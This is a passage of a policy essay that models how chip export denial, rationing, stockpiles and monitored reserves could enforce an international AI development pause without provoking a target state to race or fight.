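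Conditional denial has two other weaknesses. The coalition has to detect the forbidden act, and a secret training run may be nearly finished before anyone notices it. Companies may also cut off a target that has not committed the forbidden act, just as many exporters to Russia stopped selling goods that nobody had banned. The target would then have less reason to comply, because it would already be suffering the penalty. Detection requires inspectors, while precise rules and guaranteed licences for the permitted supply would help prevent unwarranted cutoffs.

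The coalition could limit high-bandwidth memory (HBM) early and quietly, before restricting finished accelerators. In early 2024, before the press began to report on a coming ban, the United States and South Korea could have asked the three main makers to sell China no more than usual. Without the final rush of sales, Huawei would have run short of HBM before it had a chip that didn't need it.

This design is good at preventing hoarding, since memory is easier to store usefully than accelerators are. The target could still buy finished chips, so its computing power would not drop at first. But the control would weaken the domestic industry the target is counting on to replace imports. If a memory shortage halved the invented target's output from 10 to 5, its stock would eventually settle at 25 instead of 50 once imports ended. A government that lost hope of supplying itself would have a stronger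 reason to act early. It would also notice unfilled orders within weeks, and the secrecy would make it suspect that more controls were coming.

| Design | Room to hoard | Speed of loss | Clarity about the end point | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise cut with a ration | Small, apart from existing stocks | Imports drop at once; computing power holds steady if the ration covers wear | Good if the coalition guarantees the ration | Easy: raise the ration |
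| Published schedule with caps | Small or large, depending on the first cap | Slow, with a known date for the last supplies | Very good, but the end point is zero | Fairly easy, though each delay makes the next date less believable |
| Steps that depend on conduct | Large unless a cap applies throughout | None until the target breaks a rule, then fast | Good if the rules are precise | Easy in law, harder if companies have left |
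| Early, quiet control of memory | Small for memory, large for accelerators | Delayed, then sharp for domestic production | Poor | Easy in law, but suspicion remains |

The ration and the conduct rules work best together. The ration stops the target from building a large stockpile and gives it little to fear from waiting, while the rules give it something to lose by acting. Neither takes away the chips it already has. If those chips are enough for a crash programme that could produce a decisive AI system, the target may still gamble on one, and the export schedule then matters less than access to its data centres.

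China is buying very few chips from Nvidia in December 2026. A ration would give it more, so a coalition could offer one as a concession. The coalition would have to count the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong in the deal, because Beijing could admit them all and go well beyond any modest ration. It is mostly too late to use the quiet design on HBM itself, but a coalition could still try it on the machines that CXMT needs to make its own HBM.

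Reversal may get harder with time under any of these designs. Kwon and colleagues found that trade recovered and rose above its earlier level after sanctions lasting six years or less, but showed little sign of returning to that level after longer ones. These are averages, and countries differed widely. The pattern may also partly reflect that the worst disputes last longest. But buyers who have spent years finding other suppliers have less reason to come back, and the American controls on AI chips are already more than four years old.

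## When the denial is meant to end

The oil embargo on Japan was to last until Japan gave in, and the American chip controls on China have no end date. Chip denial that enforces a temporary pause differs from both because the target can expect its supply to recover. A target that would fight over a permanent loss may accept a short one if it believes the denial will end soon.

### What a recovery is worth

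In the preventive-war example, each year counted for 0.9 of the one before, a lasting share of 0.6 a year was worth 6.0 to the target, and war was worth 5.0. Now suppose that denial cuts the yearly value of peace to 0.3 for n years, after which it returns to 0.6. Waiting is then worth:

3 + 3 × 0.9ⁿ

The first 3 is the value of getting 0.3 a year forever. The rest is the present value of getting back the other 0.3 a year after n years. Waiting is worth 5.43 if denial lasts two years, 4.77 if it lasts five and 3.0 if it is permanent. The target therefore waits out a two-year denial but not a five-year one, and the longest denial it would wait out is about 3.8 years.

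That limit depends heavily on the cost of acting. If war cost the target 2 instead of 1, the target would tolerate more than ten years of denial, and at a cost of 3 it would have no reason to fight even permanent denial. The example therefore applies better to a crash AI programme than to a war between nuclear powers.

The danger is greatest at the start. About 14 months into a five-year denial, the target has less than 3.8 years left and would rather wait, if it still believes the denial will end on schedule. A slower start can therefore help. In the table, phased denial leaves the target with 0.5 in the first year, 0.4 in the second and 0.3 after that, while a two-year stockpile leaves it with 0.6 for both years. The target waits wherever the figure is above 5.0.

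| Length of denial | Abrupt, no stockpile | Phased over two years | Abrupt, two-year stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5.43 | 5.72 | 6.00 |
| Five years | 4.77 | 5.06 | 5.34 |
| Ten years | 4.05 | 4.34 | 4.62 |
| Permanent | 3.00 | 3.29 | 3.57 |

Phasing changes the target's choice only if denial lasts between about 3.8 and 5.3 years. If the pause is shorter, the target would have waited anyway, and the coalition gains nothing by giving up some restraint. The target acts regardless if the pause is longer. The table assumes a fixed end date, so a slow start uses up part of the pause. If the pause ends only when some condition holds, a slow start may just move the whole loss to later years.

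### How long a pause might last

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the shortest serious proposal. It suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve later ones, but it would go on training and could use its older models for research. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

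That is why the wait causes so little delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait for its own models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate that offer is.

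Chip denial could hardly enforce a wait this short. At a wear-out rate of 5% a year, a target would lose about 1% of its accelerators in 90 days. The American rule of November 2026 gave some data centres 90 days to get a licence, and a similar grace period could last the whole wait. A two-year stockpile would last eight to twelve times as long as the wait.

In his September essay, Amodei hoped to gain more time, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. A two-year stockpile could outlast that too, but China does not seem to have one at present. Its stock of foreign memory has probably almost run out, and the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong equal about eight months of Huawei's 2026 output, which would cover a 90-day wait but not a two-year pause.

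Other proposals run much longer. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough to make superintelligence safe, and that a halt could last decades. The AI Futures Project recommends a scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in the scenario's announcement that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without action by the American and Chinese governments. China helps to lead both plans, so the target would be some other state, or China itself if it later withdrew. A two-year stockpile would not make ten years of denial bearable for a target that cared as much as the one in the example.

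AI can also improve a lot in two years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI succeeds at half the time. If that pace holds, time horizons would less than double during a 90-day wait but grow roughly a hundredfold in two years.

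Such multiples are a rough guide. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed earlier data from METR, the group behind these measurements, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that equal multiples are not equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

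Faster progress makes each year of denial look worse to leaders who think AI is decisive. If denial took away all of the 0.6 a year instead of half, the target's limit would drop from 3.8 years to 1.7. This applies mainly when the coalition keeps advancing, because if the coalition has really stopped, the frontier no longer moves away while the target waits.

### If the pause might become permanent

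Suppose the coalition announces a two-year denial, but the target fears it will never end. Waiting is worth 5.43 if the denial ends on time and 3.0 if it never ends, so the target waits only if it thinks the chance of a timely end is above about 82%, and few governments would have that much confidence in a rival.

Trust matters most when denial also takes away the target's ability to respond. The 82% confidence requirement is for a target that will be too weak after two years to do anything about a broken promise. If the target could still act then on today's terms, it would need only 47% confidence to wait. With a full two-year stockpile, it would wait even if it were sure that the coalition was lying, because two good years followed by war are worth 5.19, more than war now.

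Many proposed pauses would end when a condition is met, which is harder to trust than a date. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants to pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. A target outside the agreement would have no say in whether the conditions had been met. The two founding members, the United States and China, would have to agree on any change of policy, so either could probably keep the restrictions in place by refusing.

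If a target thought that denial had the same chance of ending each year, it would wait only if that chance were at least 22%, meaning that denial would last four and a half years or less on average. Denial that ends only when a condition is met would last far longer than that if the condition takes decades to meet.

Short pauses can also grow, as they could at the agency's discretion in Amodei's proposal. One version of the delay in annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, starts at 10 days and could increase to 90. The increase is sensible because some faults in more capable models take longer to find, but the target would see a limit that only gets longer.

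China would also ask how far supply would recover when the pause ends, since Amodei wants to keep the existing American controls while seeking an agreement with Beijing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that the November essay also backs three bills intended to restrain China. In the example, the recovery has to be nearly complete for the target to wait. If the yearly value recovered only to 0.55, a two-year denial would be just tolerable. If it recovered to 0.5, waiting would be worth 4.62 and the target would act.

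A coalition could make the planned end of the denial more believable by restoring part of the chip supply early, as governments sometimes do with sanctions relief. The target could then check the first delivery before relying on the rest. It would help more if the coalition also said which older controls it would lift.

### The stockpile that calms the target also weakens the pause

A target with no stockpile acts against a five-year denial. If it has enough chips to cover the first two years, waiting is worth 5.34 and the target does not act. But its AI work is unrestrained for those two years, so the pause affects it only after 40% of the five years has passed.

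A coalition that mainly wants to avoid a war might accept this, but one that fears superintelligence built anywhere would find it harder to accept, because two years may be all that a crash programme needs. A large stock of chips could quickly exceed the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, which bans any run of more than 10²⁴ operations. The Horinger data centre, with the estimated computing power of 81,000 H100s, could perform that many in about nine hours at 40% of its top speed.

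The stockpile may also raise the value of acting. In the example, each percentage point added to the target's chance of success is worth 0.1. If the extra chips raised a crash programme's chance of success by more than about 3.4 points, acting at once would be worth more than 5.34, and the stockpile would have made the target more dangerous.

Even with its stockpile, the target might progress slowly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. A target that had relied on copying would have to do original work once it caught up with the halted leaders. This makes it less risky to leave the target some chips, though nobody knows how much less.

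The coalition could also allow a stockpile covering only one year of the five, which would make waiting worth 5.07, just enough. The second year adds a margin of safety against war but also allows another year without restraint.

### When a cap, a monitored reserve or a ration would help

A cap on use lets the target keep its chips and run existing AI services, but bars large training runs. If denial mainly deprives the target of ordinary economic use, a cap returns most of that value without allowing frontier work. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would need about two years to reach their training limit, so the target could keep small clusters without inspection.

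But a state that accepts inspectors and a limit on training has in effect joined the pause. A cap therefore suits a government that objects to signing the agreement or to how its rivals run it, but does little about one that wants frontier AI. AI-assisted research has also weakened caps on training. Scher and colleagues concede that once an existing model can automate much of AI development, the rules must also cover the running of models, and METR's latest findings suggest that this point is getting close. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

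A monitored reserve would keep chips under seal and release them to the target if the coalition failed to end denial on time. In the example, this only modestly addresses the fear that denial will be permanent. A reserve worth two years of supply lowers the confidence the target needs in a two-year denial from 82% to 78%, and one worth five years lowers it to 70%. The reserve would do more if the released chips also restored the target's ability to act, though the coalition would like that much less.

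Where to keep a reserve is another difficulty, because the target could seize one on its own soil and the coalition could refuse to hand over one held on coalition territory. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, states address the general problem of stored computing power by deliberately entering a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each would know that its chips were vulnerable to the others. That might deter a state from breaking open a reserve, but it also requires every state to leave its data centres exposed.

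A ration eases the conflict best in this example. The coalition delivers the chips that would have made up the two-year stockpile evenly over the five years, so the target gets 0.42 a year until denial ends. Waiting is then worth 5.26, almost as much as with the stockpile. The target never has two years of full computing power in hand, and the coalition can stop deliveries if the target starts a forbidden training run. But the target has to trust the coalition to keep delivering.

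### What lasts after the pause

Chip factories built during the denial will keep running after it ends, and they can even replace the coalition's promise to end it. Suppose the target's own industry makes up another sixth of its loss each year, and so recovers completely after six years. Waiting is then worth 5.11 even if the coalition never lifts the denial. A target with good prospects of supplying itself therefore has little need to trust the coalition's promise. Controls on chipmaking machines remove those prospects, which makes a believable end date more important.

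The target gains most from these factories. It would probably protect them when imports resumed, as Beijing has protected Huawei, so the coalition's chipmakers would not get all their old customers back. Under Epoch AI's forecast, China's industry would still be tiny compared with Nvidia after a two-year pause starting now. After a ten-year pause, the coalition might have much less to offer, and a threat to cut supplies again would be less effective.

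Better algorithms last too, and they can favour either side. After five years of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the same chips could do the work of a stock 243 times as large. The agreement they propose would restrict research to prevent this, but a state outside it could continue the research. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If a target with 100 units of computing power made a discovery of that size and kept it secret, it could do the work of 720 units, more than a coalition with 500.

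A state short of chips may find such discoveries harder to make. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that some algorithms may only show their value at a larger scale, so progress could be much slower if training runs stopped growing. Davidson also counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against such a slowdown. The 243-fold gain is best read as the gain if denial did not slow research at all.

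Stored chips make a sudden jump possible when the pause ends. Annawang warns that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", in which methods improve while nobody uses them at full scale. The next large training run then gets all the gains at once. If the coalition kept doubling its chips each year for other purposes, a two-year pause would leave it with four times the computing power and algorithms up to nine times as efficient, a combined jump of up to 36-fold. A target whose chip stock stayed level would gain only from the algorithms, by up to ninefold.

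The target could foresee this, so the last months of a pause may bring another closing window. A coalition could reduce the danger by limiting its own chip purchases and by raising the training limit in steps rather than removing it all at once. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored AI project should exist before restrictions lift, so that there is less of a race to restart. In the *AI 2040* scenario, all AI research is public, so that no state could come out of the delay with a secret method.

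Some people expect AI progress to recover slowly after the denial ends, rather than jump. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum, and that a pause would probably bring an AI winter from which the industry would struggle to recover. The coalition might then be unable to resume supplies even if it wanted to, because chip factories would have shrunk. This seems less likely if the pause leaves existing AI services running, since those would still need chips.

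### Whether the target believes the coalition has stopped

A target that thinks the coalition is secretly still training will see denial as an ordinary attempt to get ahead. It will expect a larger loss each year, and it will doubt the promised end date because it believes the coalition lied about the halt.

China would have some grounds for suspicion. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In effect, he wants a slower race that America still wins. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two main powers to assume that the other is hiding chips, and warn that this could cause the agreement to collapse.

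Outside evaluators can help only if they can share what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of an outside group getting deep access to a leading company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that publishing it could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable precaution, and a report on a halt would probably need similar cuts. But officials in Beijing would then have to take an American organisation's word about an American company. They would want their own inspectors, or evidence they could check from outside, such as the coalition's chip purchases and the power use of its data centres.

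Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would look for ways to slow China down only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. Denial would therefore come after China had had time to inspect the American halt. But the United States would use up part of its short lead before getting any agreement in return.
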